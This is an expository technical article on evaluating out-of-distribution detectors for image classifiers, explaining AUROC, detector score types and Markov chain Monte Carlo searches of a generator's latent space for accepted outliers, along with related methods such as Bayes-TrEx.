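# Testing outlier detectors by sampling a generator with Markov chains

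## Outlier detectors and how they are usually tested

An outlier detector is a program that decides whether an input resembles the data on which a machine-learning system was trained. Engineers place it in front of a classifier to filter out inputs that do not. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, give the example of a system that classifies traffic signs. Given a photograph of a cat, the classifier can only answer with the name of a sign, and it may do so with high confidence. Researchers call the traffic sign images in-distribution inputs, or inliers, because the training distribution could have produced them. The cat photograph is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, because the training distribution could not have produced it, or almost never would.

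Anything that is not a traffic sign counts as an outlier, so nobody can test a detector on every possible outlier. The usual test uses a fixed collection of outlier images and can miss failures on images outside it. A newer kind of test searches for failures by running a Markov chain, a type of random walk, through the inputs of an image generator to find pictures that are plainly outliers but that the detector accepts.

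### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

An outlier detector gives each input x a detector score f(x), with higher scores for more outlying inputs. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) The detector rejects x if f(x) exceeds a threshold η and accepts it otherwise. The inputs it accepts, and so treats as in-distribution, form its low-score region.

Lowering the threshold rejects more cats, which are outliers, but also more traffic signs, which are inliers. Controlling how often the detector wrongly rejects inliers requires only inliers. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that one can score a held-out set of inliers and set the threshold so that the detector rejects, for example, 5 percent of them. But no number of inliers can show how many outliers the detector accepts at that threshold.

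To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers that the detector rejects against the share of inliers that it wrongly rejects, as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the AUROC as a standard measure for this task in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that scores at random.

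If a detector gives three inliers scores of 1, 2 and 4 and three outliers scores of 3, 5 and 6, there are nine outlier-inlier pairs. The outliers at 5 and 6 score higher than all three inliers, and the outlier at 3 scores higher than two of them. The outlier therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 4.5 accepts one outlier, a threshold of 2.5 rejects one inlier, and no threshold avoids both errors.

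Because the AUROC is an average over pairs, rare failures barely change it. Suppose that 999 outliers score above every inlier and one outlier scores below every inlier. The AUROC is then 0.999, even though the detector rates that one outlier as more likely to be a traffic sign than any actual traffic sign.

### Where the score comes from

Most detectors reduce their evidence to one number and compare it with one threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts them by the source of that evidence. The source that takes the least computation is the classifier's confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these, with its sign reversed, as the score. This probability is misleading if read literally. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave the most probable digit 91 percent on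 average. Real digits generally got even higher values, though, and the AUROC against noise was 0.90.

A second group of detectors scores an input by how far its features, the activations it produces inside a trained network, are from those of the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary more.

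Other detectors use a generative model that has learned a probability density p(x) over whole inputs. The score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), so inputs with low density under the model score high.

Some detectors score an input by its reconstruction error, which doesn't require estimating a density. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input x and rebuilds it as r(x), and the score is the squared difference between the two, f(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖². The network is meant to rebuild only inputs that resemble its training data, but *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) shows that an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits also rebuilt an all-black image and characters from other alphabets.

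### Two definitions of an outlier

Let p(x) now stand for the true density of the training distribution. An outlier can be defined as a point x outside the support of that distribution, where p(x) = 0, or as a point where p(x) ≤ ρ for some level ρ. The two definitions are the same when ρ = 0. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses the second definition, under which the detector's task is to estimate the regions of low density and −log p(x) is a natural score.

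The trouble with a positive level is that density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, and a change of coordinates stretches some regions and squeezes others. If an invertible map h re-describes each x as h(x), the density at the new point is, in one dimension,

p_new(h(x)) = p(x) / |h′(x)|.

In more dimensions the Jacobian determinant of h, which measures the local change of volume, replaces the slope h′(x).

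Suppose that the inliers are numbers between 0 and 1 with density 2x, and set ρ = 0.5. The outliers within that range are the numbers up to 0.25. If we record the same data as y = x², the slope of the map is 2x, so the new density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere and there are no outliers in the range. If we instead record the data as y = x⁴, the density at the point corresponding to x is 1/(2x²). That is 50 at x = 0.1 and about 0.62 at x = 0.9, where the original densities were 0.2 and 1.8. This reverses the ranking of the points by density, although the information in the data is the same.

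Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is quite general, since under weak assumptions an invertible map can turn a density into a uniform one. They add that a grid of pixel values is only one way to record a scene, and whether its contents are anomalous should not depend on how it is recorded.

The support definition does not have this problem, since no invertible map can make an impossible input possible. But under this definition, a density that is positive everywhere, such as a Gaussian, has no outliers, and Le Lan and Dinh assume such a density. It is also impossible to write down the support of a distribution of photographs. Yoon, Noh and Park argue that two well-known image collections lie outside each other's support because a classifier can separate them perfectly, but strictly speaking, that is evidence only about the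 images in the collections, not about every image the two sources might produce.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes a third approach and defines "out of distribution" for whole distributions. One distribution is out of distribution relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in a region of input-label pairs where the other has almost none. Unlike the density at a point, the probability of a region stays the same under a change of coordinates. However, the definition doesn't determine whether a single image is out of distribution, which is what a detector has to decide. In practice, people decide by looking at the images, for example by seeing that a picture of a house number is not a photograph of a frog.

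### The two-dataset test

The standard test relies on that human judgement. Experimenters choose one dataset as the inliers and another, with plainly different content, as the outliers. A common pair is CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, aeroplanes and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing. SVHN contains images of house numbers from Google Street View, with 26,032 for testing. Images in both sets measure 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. The detector trains on the CIFAR-10 training images and then scores the test images of both sets. The AUROC summarises how well the scores separate the two sets.

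Current practice is stricter than testing on a single pair of inlier and outlier datasets. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues prescribe six outlier sets in two groups. The "near" group contains photographs of other objects, from which they removed 1,203 images whose content overlapped with CIFAR-10. The "far" group, which they expect to be easier to detect, includes SVHN. Much recent work has also moved to larger inlier sets, and *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand classes, as the default.

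SVHN was not always easy to detect. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10. The paper measured the model's negative log-likelihood, a detector score, in bits per dimension, which is the total in bits divided by the number of values in the image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. The model therefore scored SVHN's house numbers, which were not in its training data, as more normal than new CIFAR-10 images, by about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern.

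Reversing the sign of the score does not fix the problem, because the effect occurs in only one direction. When Bomatter and colleagues repeated the experiment with a recent type of flow model, the likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and SVHN as the outliers, but 0.980 when the two datasets were swapped.

One explanation is that in many dimensions, the region where density is highest can contain very little of the probability. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard Gaussian. Its density is highest at the origin, but in d dimensions nearly all samples lie about √d away, which is about 55 for d = 3,072. A point at the origin therefore has a higher density than almost every sample but resembles none of them. Other researchers blame errors in the fitted models, and the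 matter is not settled.

Other kinds of scores did better. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which range from 0.90 to 0.92 for basic classifier confidence and reach 0.939 for a plain Mahalanobis distance. By 2022 the best detectors scored almost the same on this pair, as a selection of Yoon and colleagues' results on the ordinary SVHN test images shows.

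| Detector | Score | Outlier images used to build it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | negative log-likelihood | none | 0.069 |
| PixelCNN++ | negative log-likelihood | none | 0.076 |
| Plain autoencoder | reconstruction error | none | 0.080 |
| Mahalanobis, tuned | distance in feature space | 1,000 SVHN images | 0.993 |
| Outlier Exposure | classifier confidence | a large auxiliary collection | 0.997 |
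| CSI | distance in feature space | none | 0.998 |

Part of the tuned Mahalanobis detector's result comes from tuning it on images from SVHN, the same dataset used to test it. Testing on different SVHN images does not solve this problem, because a detector can learn to recognise one outlier dataset instead of novelty, and that skill carries over perfectly from one half of the dataset to the other (*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, 2026).

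Even a genuine score of 0.99 may not show that a detector recognises what is in a picture. Wang and colleagues built a test from a linear model of how neighbouring pixel values depend on one another. It used no deep network and no information about what a picture shows, yet it scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The two collections evidently differ in texture and smoothness, so a detector can tell them apart without recognising digits or animals. Against CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the same linear test scored only 0.67.

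### What a fixed set of outliers misses

A detector that rejects cats may accept dogs, so researchers usually test on more datasets, and new ones keep exposing failures. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) gathered 655 images that had been included in the ImageNet-1k validation set by mistake and belong to none of its classes. At a true positive rate of 95 percent, every combination of classifier and detector they tested had a false positive rate of at least 51 percent.

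Adding more datasets doesn't supply the variations missing from each one, which is the problem Yoon and colleagues set out to address. Photographs of cats differ in fur colour, eye colour, pose and lighting. If ten such features took only five values each, a complete set would need 5¹⁰ photographs, nearly ten million, and most of these features vary continuously. Any real collection therefore omits most combinations. The detector may accept some of the missing cats without lowering its AUROC, because they are not in the test.

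One established way of going beyond the fixed images is to alter them slightly. A norm-ball attack starts from an outlier x_out and looks for the lowest detector score within a small distance ε of it:

x_adv = argmin f(x) over all x with max_i |x_i − x_out,i| ≤ ε.

The index i runs over the 3,072 values in the image, so the attack may change every value, but none by more than ε. Yoon and colleagues use ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ball is really a cube with sides of 0.02, and it fills at most 0.02³⁰⁷² of the space of possible images, about one part in 10⁵²¹⁹. Nearly all of that space is noise, but the ball also contains very few of the meaningful images. Around a photograph of a white 7 on a blue wall, it contains only pictures that look like that photograph. A version with a green wall, or with the 7 shifted a little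 to the left, lies outside the ball. A detector can therefore reject every image in the ball and still accept the green version.

One way to produce the green version is with a generator, a function g that turns a short vector z, the latent code, into a full input g(z). Yoon and colleagues trained a generator called StyleGAN2 on SVHN. It computes all 3,072 values of an image from a latent code of 64 numbers. Random codes give realistic house numbers, including some that were never photographed. A small step in z usually changes the image a little, and a series of steps can lead to a very different digit, colour and background.

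## How a Markov chain searches a generator

A generator turns the hunt for accepted outliers into a search for latent codes z with a low detector score f(g(z)). Yoon and colleagues call the set of all images g(z) the variation model. If the generator produces only house numbers, every image in the set is an outlier for a detector trained on CIFAR-10, and the worst failure is the image with the lowest score. The goal is therefore to find

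z* = argmin f(g(z)) over all latent codes z.

The score is like the height of a landscape above the latent space. In the valleys, the detector misclassifies house numbers as CIFAR-10 photographs. A method that only moves downhill stops at the bottom of the valley it starts in. This local minimum may lie well above the global minimum, the lowest point of the landscape. The landscape usually has many valleys because the score comes from two neural networks in sequence, a generator and a detector.

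### From a minimum to a distribution

Yoon and colleagues replace the minimisation with a looser problem. They define a probability distribution over latent codes that favours low scores, the adversarial distribution:

p(z) = exp(−f(g(z))/T) / Z.

The temperature T is a positive constant. Z is the integral of exp(−f(g(z))/T) over the whole latent space, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. In physics, the score is the energy of a system, and a system at temperature T is more likely to be in a low-energy state.

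Nobody can compute Z for a realistic generator. With 64 coordinates, a grid of only ten values per coordinate has 10⁶⁴ points, and each point costs one run of the generator and the detector. But Z is the same for every code, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

p(z_new) / p(z_old) = exp((f(g(z_old)) − f(g(z_new)))/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly this ratio favours lower scores. If one code scores 1 lower than another, its density is e^(1/T) times as high, which is about 2.7 times at T = 1 and about 22,000 times at T = 0.1. As T tends to 0, the ratio grows without limit for any difference in score, so all the probability gathers around the codes with the lowest score, and drawing a sample amounts to solving the original minimisation. As T grows, the ratio tends to 1 and the distribution becomes uniform.

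The effect of a temperature depends on the units of the score. Glow's negative log-likelihood for a small image runs to thousands of bits, while a classifier's confidence lies between 0 and 1, so T = 1 would be very cold for Glow and very hot for the classifier. Yoon and colleagues therefore rescale each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on inliers. This does not entirely remove the problem, because the adversarial distribution also depends on the gaps between scores. Cubing a score changes those gaps but leaves the AUROC and z* the same, since both depend only on the order of the scores. Two detectors that rank all images identically may therefore not be equally easy to search.

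The integral Z must also be finite, which it isn't if the score is bounded and z can be any vector. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by confining the codes for their StyleGAN2 generator to the surface of a sphere. In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) search for inputs that give a classifier a chosen confidence. They instead multiply their target by the density from which the generator normally draws its codes, which also makes the search favour codes that the generator would often receive in ordinary use.

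### Metropolis-Hastings

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) builds a chain that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability under a chosen distribution. Yoon and colleagues use an MCMC rule called Metropolis-Hastings, which works as follows for the adversarial distribution.

1. Draw a random latent code z_old, generate its image and record the score f(old).
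2. Add a small random vector, usually Gaussian, to z_old. The result is the proposal z_new.
3. Generate the image g(z_new) and record its score f(new).
4. Compute the acceptance probability min(1, exp((f(old) − f(new))/T)).
5. With that probability, move to z_new. Otherwise stay at z_old and count it once more.
6. Go back to step 2, starting from the current code.

The chain accepts every proposal that lowers the score and some that raise it. It accepts a proposal that raises the score by 1 with probability 0.37 at temperature T = 1, but only 0.000045 (about 1 in 22,000) at T = 0.1. At a low temperature, the chain therefore does little more than try proposals and keep those that lower the score.

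To see why the rule gives the right frequencies, take code A with a score of 2 and code B with a score of 3, at T = 1. The adversarial distribution makes A e times as probable as B, so suppose the chain is at A 2,718 times for every 1,000 times it is at B. The proposals are symmetric, so the chain is as likely to propose B from A as A from B. It accepts every proposed move from B to A but only 36.8 percent of those from A to B. Since 36.8 percent of 2,718 is 1,000, the chain moves equally often in each direction, and the proportions stay the same. Statisticians call this condition detailed balance. Neal (2011) shows in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* how it leaves the target distribution unchanged from one step to the next.

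If a proposal rule favours one direction, the traffic no longer balances. The remedy is to multiply the ratio in step 4 by the probability of proposing the move back, divided by the probability of proposing the move forward. (The appendix of Yoon and colleagues prints the score difference in step 4 the other way round, which would drive the chain uphill. Their chains did reach low scores, so this is presumably a misprint.)

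Each step needs only one new image and its score, so a tester can search a detector without access to its internal workings. The method also works when there is no gradient, the vector of slopes that gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. Booth and colleagues use Metropolis moves when their generator is a program that renders three-dimensional scenes, because they cannot differentiate the renderer.

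For a search, the tester keeps the image with the lowest score in the whole run. That image is an extreme case, and the tester can learn little from it about what typical accepted outliers look like. To get a sample from p(z), the tester instead keeps a state from late in the run, when the chain has had time to lose the influence of its starting point.

### Gibbs sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

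Gibbs sampling is a different MCMC rule for the same target. (It shares only a name with the Gibbs distribution.) It holds all coordinates of z fixed except one, and redraws that one from its conditional distribution:

p(z_i | all other coordinates) ∝ exp(−f(g(z))/T).

Suppose one coordinate sets the colour of the wall behind a house number and can take three values. With everything else fixed, the three images score 1, 2 and 4. At T = 1 their weights are e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻⁴, or 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The sampler draws a colour with these probabilities, moves to the next coordinate, and returns to the first after the last. It accepts every draw and needs no step size.

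Gibbs sampling suits generators with few coordinates, or with discrete ones such as shape and colour, for which a small Gaussian step makes no sense. It takes a lot of computation for a code like StyleGAN2's, because the conditional distribution of a continuous coordinate has no formula when f and g are neural networks. One would have to approximate it, for example on a grid. With 20 grid points for each of 64 coordinates, one sweep would take 1,280 runs of the generator and detector.

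The sampler also moves slowly when coordinates must change together. For example, a detector might give a score of 0 to a white digit on a green wall and to a green digit on a white wall, but a score of 5 when digit and wall have the same colour. To get from one accepted combination to the other, the sampler must first change one colour, which raises the score to 5. At T = 1, it does this about once in 150 redraws. A Metropolis proposal that swaps both colours at once would be accepted on the first attempt.

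Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can be used when both networks have gradients. Neal describes it with a frictionless puck that slides over a surface, whose height here would be f(g(z))/T. Each iteration gives the puck a random push, simulates its slide in small steps, and proposes its final position. A Metropolis test on the puck's total energy then corrects for simulation errors. According to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), the main advantage is that the chain can make large moves and still accept most of them. A random walk has no preferred direction, so after n steps it has typically moved a distance proportional to √n, whereas the puck keeps its direction and moves a distance proportional to n. In Neal's example of a valley ten times as long as it is wide, a random walk needs around 100 accepted moves to reach a nearly independent state, and HMC has roughly a tenfold advantage.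 Booth and colleagues use HMC when their generator is a neural network.

The Langevin algorithm, a simpler relative of HMC, takes one step down the gradient and adds Gaussian noise. *Beyond Smoothness and Convexity* (2025) analyses it as a way to minimise functions with many valleys, and cautions that the best sampler may depend on the problem.

### Depth and volume

At any temperature above 0, the probability in a valley depends on its volume as well as its depth. Suppose a valley with a score of −1 fills 1 percent of the latent space and every code outside it scores 4. At T = 1, the valley has a weight of 0.01 × e¹ = 0.0272 and the rest has 0.99 × e⁻⁴ = 0.0181, so the valley holds 0.0272/0.0453, or 60 percent, of the probability. At T = 0.5, the same calculation gives 99.6 percent.

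If the valley fills only one part in ten billion, it holds 0.0000015 percent of the probability at T = 1, and a chain almost never finds it, even though it contains the worst failure in the generator. The table shows that lowering the temperature changes these shares a great deal. Its last column gives e^(5/T), roughly the number of attempts a chain needs to climb out of the valley, from −1 to 4.

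| Temperature | Acceptance of a rise of 1 | Probability in a valley filling 1% | Probability in a valley filling 1 part in 10¹⁰ | Attempts to climb out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 60% | 0.0000015% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 0.0002% | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | almost 100% | 88% | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 5 × 10²¹ |

At T = 0.2 the tiny valley holds 88 percent of the probability, but a chain that starts outside it is no more likely to find it than before. Every code outside the valley scores 4, so the chain accepts every proposal there at any temperature and moves at random until it happens to land in the valley. The adversarial distribution describes where the chain would eventually spend its time, which can be very different from where it goes in a run of practical length.

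A cleverer method would not do better on such a landscape. Talwar (2019) proves this in *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization* with a function that is 0 everywhere in a ball of radius 1 except for a dip inside a smaller ball of radius 2ε. Until an algorithm queries a point in the dip, it cannot distinguish the function from one that is 0 everywhere, and gradients do not help because they are 0 too. In d dimensions, an algorithm that makes fewer than (1/(4ε))^d queries has at most a 2^(−d) chance of hitting the dip. For a dip of radius 0.1 in 64 dimensions, that number of queries is about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

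A valley can easily be tiny in a latent space of this size. One that spans 70 percent of the range of every one of 64 coordinates fills 0.7⁶⁴ of the space, or about one part in eight billion. A search is feasible if the valley is surrounded by a slope, so that the score falls a little each time one more coordinate comes into range. The chain can then get the coordinates right one by one instead of all at once. In the example, the surroundings are flat, so the chain has no slope to follow. The 1 percent valley hardly requires a Markov chain, since 500 codes drawn at random would hit it with a probability of more than 99 percent. The chain is useful for valleys that are too small to hit by chance but have slopes that lead into them.

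Volume also keeps the chain away from the bottom of a valley it has already found, because far more codes lie at some distance from the lowest point than close to it. Suppose the score near the bottom is f = ½(z₁² + … + z_d²). Under the adversarial distribution, each coordinate is then Gaussian with variance T, and the average score is dT/2 above the minimum. For d = 64 and T = 1, this is 32, with a standard deviation of less than 6, so even the lowest score in a long run stays well above the minimum. Bringing the average down to 0.1 would take a temperature of about 0.003.

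### Does the chain visit every minimum?

Yoon and colleagues write that the chain is guaranteed to visit every minimum of the score, given enough steps. The guarantee rests on ergodicity, which means that the chain cannot stay trapped in one part of the space forever. A Gaussian proposal has some chance of landing in any region, so the claim is correct in the long run. Strictly, the chain comes arbitrarily close to each minimum, since it has no chance of hitting a single point exactly. In practice, the number of steps needed matters most.

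Physicists have studied the same problem for a particle that moves downhill in a landscape while random noise shakes it. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the results for low temperatures. The mean time to get from one valley to another is approximately

C × exp(barrier/T),

where the barrier is the height of the lowest pass on the way, measured from the bottom of the valley that the particle leaves. The factor C depends on the shape of the valley and the pass, and a broader pass makes the crossing faster. The exponential comes from repeated attempts. In each period of fixed length the particle crosses with a probability of about exp(−barrier/T), and it needs on average the inverse of that number of periods. A Metropolis chain with small steps behaves in much the same way, while larger steps may jump across a narrow ridge.

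For a barrier of 5, the exponential is about 150 at T = 1 and 5 × 10²¹ at T = 0.1. At a million steps per second, 5 × 10²¹ steps would take more than a hundred million years. So the low temperature that concentrates the distribution on the deepest valley also prevents the chain from reaching it.

Momentum does not remove the difficulty. *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) studies a particle that has momentum, like Neal's puck. At low temperatures, this particle also stays near one minimum for very long periods. For distributions with isolated valleys, Neal suggests tempering, which temporarily raises the temperature during the puck's slide so that the puck can get over a ridge.

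A trapped chain is also hard to recognise. Berglund cites a proof that the waiting time before an escape is nearly exponentially distributed at low temperatures, so a chain that has spent a million steps in a valley is no closer to leaving than one that has just arrived. Meanwhile, its scores fluctuate around a steady level, as they would if it had converged. The proper measure of convergence is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the distribution of the chain's state lies within a chosen distance of the target, but this cannot be determined from the output of a single chain. Running several chains from different starting points helps, because chains that settle at different levels have not mixed, but chains that agree may all have missed the same valley. Booth and colleagues call when to stop an open problem, and they set the length of their runs according to how well the sampler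 performed and how much computation each sample took.

Slow mixing is less of a problem for finding failures than for estimating a probability. If the detector accepts a house number, it has failed, whether or not the chain that found the image had mixed. Slow mixing does matter when the chain finds no failures, because they may lie in a region it never reached.

### Cooling and restarting

Simulated annealing starts the chain at a high temperature, where it crosses barriers easily, and lowers the temperature as the chain runs so that it settles in a deep valley. Whether the chain is guaranteed to reach the global minimum depends on how slowly it cools. *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* proves that, with the schedule T(t) = c/log(1 + t), where t is the number of steps so far, the chain converges to the global minimum if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest valley that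 is not a global minimum. A valley's depth is the height that the chain must climb to get out and reach lower ground.

The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains the condition with the same picture of repeated attempts. An attempt to leave a valley of depth D succeeds with probability about exp(−D/T), which under this schedule equals (1 + t)^(−D/c). If c = D, the probabilities over successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the chain will always escape again. If c is smaller than D, the sum is finite, so the chain may get stuck in the wrong valley forever.

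The schedule is too slow to use. With D = c = 5, the temperature reaches 0.5 after about 22,000 steps but takes 5 × 10²¹ steps to reach 0.1, the same number needed to cross the barrier at a fixed temperature of 0.1. Practical schedules cool much faster and lose the guarantee, but can still produce good results. Yoon and colleagues compare their method to simulated annealing, but keep the temperature fixed and rely on recording the lowest score along the way.

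Restarting, the other common remedy, means running many short chains from random codes instead of waiting for one chain to cross a barrier. If chains that start in a fraction b of the latent space end up in the worst valley, n chains all miss it with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. For b = 0.01, that is 37 percent with 100 chains and 0.7 percent with 500. The probability depends on the size of the area that drains into the valley, not on the height of the barriers. Restarts therefore work well for broad valleys behind high barriers, while a long warm chain works better for a small valley behind low barriers.

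### Is sampling better than optimisation?

Restarts work just as well with an optimiser that only moves downhill, so they don't by themselves justify using a Markov chain. For the view that sampling can sometimes be the more effective way to optimise, Yoon and colleagues cite a theoretical result from *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018). That paper compares sampling and optimisation for a function U, which would be f(g(z))/T in a search for outliers. Its two main assumptions are that the gradient of U changes no faster than some rate L, and that U is strongly convex outside a ball of radius R, which means that it curves upwards there at least as steeply as some fixed bowl. Inside the ball, U may have many valleys.

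Under these conditions, the number of steps that the Langevin algorithm needs to come within a distance δ of the target distribution is at most of the order of

e^(32LR²) × κ² × (d/δ²) × ln(d/δ²),

where κ is the ratio of L to the least curvature outside the ball. For fixed L, R and κ, this grows only slightly faster than the dimension d. By contrast, for some functions of this class, any algorithm that queries values and derivatives needs at least of the order of (LR²/ε)^(d/2) queries to get within ε of the minimum. If LR²/ε is 10 and d is 64, that is about 10³².

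The result is correct, but the two numbers measure the difficulty of different tasks. The sampler only has to draw codes with the right frequencies, and if the global minimum lies in a tiny valley with almost no probability, it can do this accurately without ever going there. Ma and colleagues note that their assumptions give the whole region containing the valleys a small probability in high dimensions. They also consider finding the minimum by sampling at a low temperature T. For the hard functions, T would have to fall roughly in proportion to ε/d. Dividing the score by T multiplies L by 1/T, and L is in the exponent of the first formula, so the number of steps becomes exponential in d again.

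Talwar gives a much simpler example of the same effect. The score can be any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance in a ball of radius 1, so no two scores differ by more than 2. The sampler draws codes uniformly from the ball and keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(−score/T). It needs at most about e^(2/T) draws on average to produce an exact sample from the adversarial distribution, whatever the dimension. At T = 1 that is about seven draws, but the samples are not much better than random codes. At T = 0.1 it is nearly 500 million. Talwar concludes that sampling is easier than optimisation mainly at high temperatures, where it is least useful for finding a minimum. He also proves that some functions are easy to minimise but NP-hard to sample from at low temperatures, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect that none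 exists. Sampling can be harder because it requires finding all the minima rather than just one.

The conditions that Ma and colleagues assume do not fit a search for outliers very well. A strongly convex function rises without limit, whereas Yoon and colleagues assume a bounded score on a bounded latent space. Multiplying by a Gaussian density for z, as Booth and colleagues do, adds a quadratic term to the negative log density, but the detector's score may still create local minima far from the centre.

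The better evidence for Metropolis-Hastings comes from an experiment by Yoon and colleagues. They compared it with coordinate descent, which lowers the score along one coordinate at a time, in a variation model that shifts, rotates, scales and shears a given house number. Coordinate descent got stuck in local minima, while the chain reached lower scores. However, that model has only five latent coordinates, and a random walk explores five dimensions far more thoroughly than 64. To choose between the methods for a larger generator, a tester would have to give a restarted optimiser and a set of chains the same number of detector runs and compare the lowest scores they find.

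## Bayes-TrEx: sampling inputs that give a classifier a chosen confidence

Several years before Yoon and colleagues searched a generator for accepted outliers, other researchers searched generators for images that a classifier gets wrong. They looked for one mistake at a time, using generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. Bayes-TrEx, by Booth and colleagues, instead samples from all the images that give a classifier a chosen confidence. If a detector uses that confidence as its score, the method can also find accepted outliers, which are outliers with high confidence.

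### Earlier searches for misclassified images

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start from a real image and look for the nearest generated image that changes the classifier's prediction. They train a GAN on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a second network, the inverter, to estimate an image's latent code. The search draws 5,000 random codes close to this estimate and widens the range in steps of 0.01 until the prediction changes for at least one generated image. It then keeps the code nearest to the estimate. Because the search uses only the classifier's predictions, it also works on a random forest, which has no gradients.

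Zhao and colleagues use the distance to the nearest such code as a measure of robustness. This distance averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90 percent accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 99 percent. However, a longer step in latent space may change the digit itself, in which case the classifier's new answer is not a mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small steps leave the digit the same. In a pilot study, people judged that 88 percent of the images found to change the forest's answer looked handwritten, but only 71 percent of those found to change the network's answer did.

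*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) avoids this assumption by asking people what each image shows. The method uses a GAN that takes a class label as well as a latent code. To generate a 3, for example, it fixes the label at 3, starts from a random code and adjusts the code by following the gradient of a loss with three terms. The first term favours images that the classifier under attack gets wrong, the second keeps the code near its starting point so that different runs give different images, and the third favours images that a second classifier still recognises as a 3. Five people then label each image, and the attack succeeds if the majority see the intended digit.

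One classifier that Song and colleagues attacked came with a proof that changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool it on no more than 5.8 percent of digits. The search found images against this classifier, and people read 88.8 percent of them as the intended digit. The researchers point out that this does not contradict the proof, which covers only small changes to existing images. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) later applied gradient search to larger images, of 128 by 128 pixels.

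Random starting points give some variety, but how often such a search finds a given kind of mistake depends on the optimiser as well as the classifier. Sampling from a stated distribution avoids this problem if the chain has mixed.

### A target without volume

Let c(x) be the classifier's confidence that image x belongs to a chosen class, and let c* be the confidence the tester wants, for example 0.5. For MNIST, Booth and colleagues use generators g with five latent coordinates. The codes z for which c(g(z)) is exactly 0.5 usually form a four-dimensional surface in this space. The surface has no volume, so a random proposal has no chance of landing on it. The target density is zero everywhere else, so there is no slope towards the surface either. A target of 1 is worse because a classifier's usual output layer can approach 1 but never reach it.

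Booth and colleagues therefore widen the target. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.05 to the confidence and ask which codes could have produced a noisy reading of exactly c*. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of these codes is

p(z | reading = c*) ∝ p(z) × exp(−(c(g(z)) − c*)² / (2σ²)).

The first factor, p(z), is the prior, the generator's usual density over codes. The second measures how closely the classifier's confidence in the image matches the target. For a target of 1, it is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.95, 0.14 at 0.9 and 0.0003 at 0.8. *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the method, which widened the target with a Dirichlet distribution instead of Gaussian noise. Each sample from a Dirichlet distribution is a set of class probabilities.

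The formula has the same structure as the adversarial distribution exp(−f(g(z))/T), with one extra factor.

| | Adversarial distribution | Bayes-TrEx |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity that lowers the probability | detector score f(g(z)) | squared distance from the target, (c(g(z)) − c*)² |
| Constant that divides it | T | 2σ², or 0.005 |
| Extra factor | none | prior p(z) |
| Limit for a very small constant | codes with the lowest score | codes that meet the target, typical ones favoured |
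| Limit for a very large constant | all codes equally likely | the generator's ordinary outputs |

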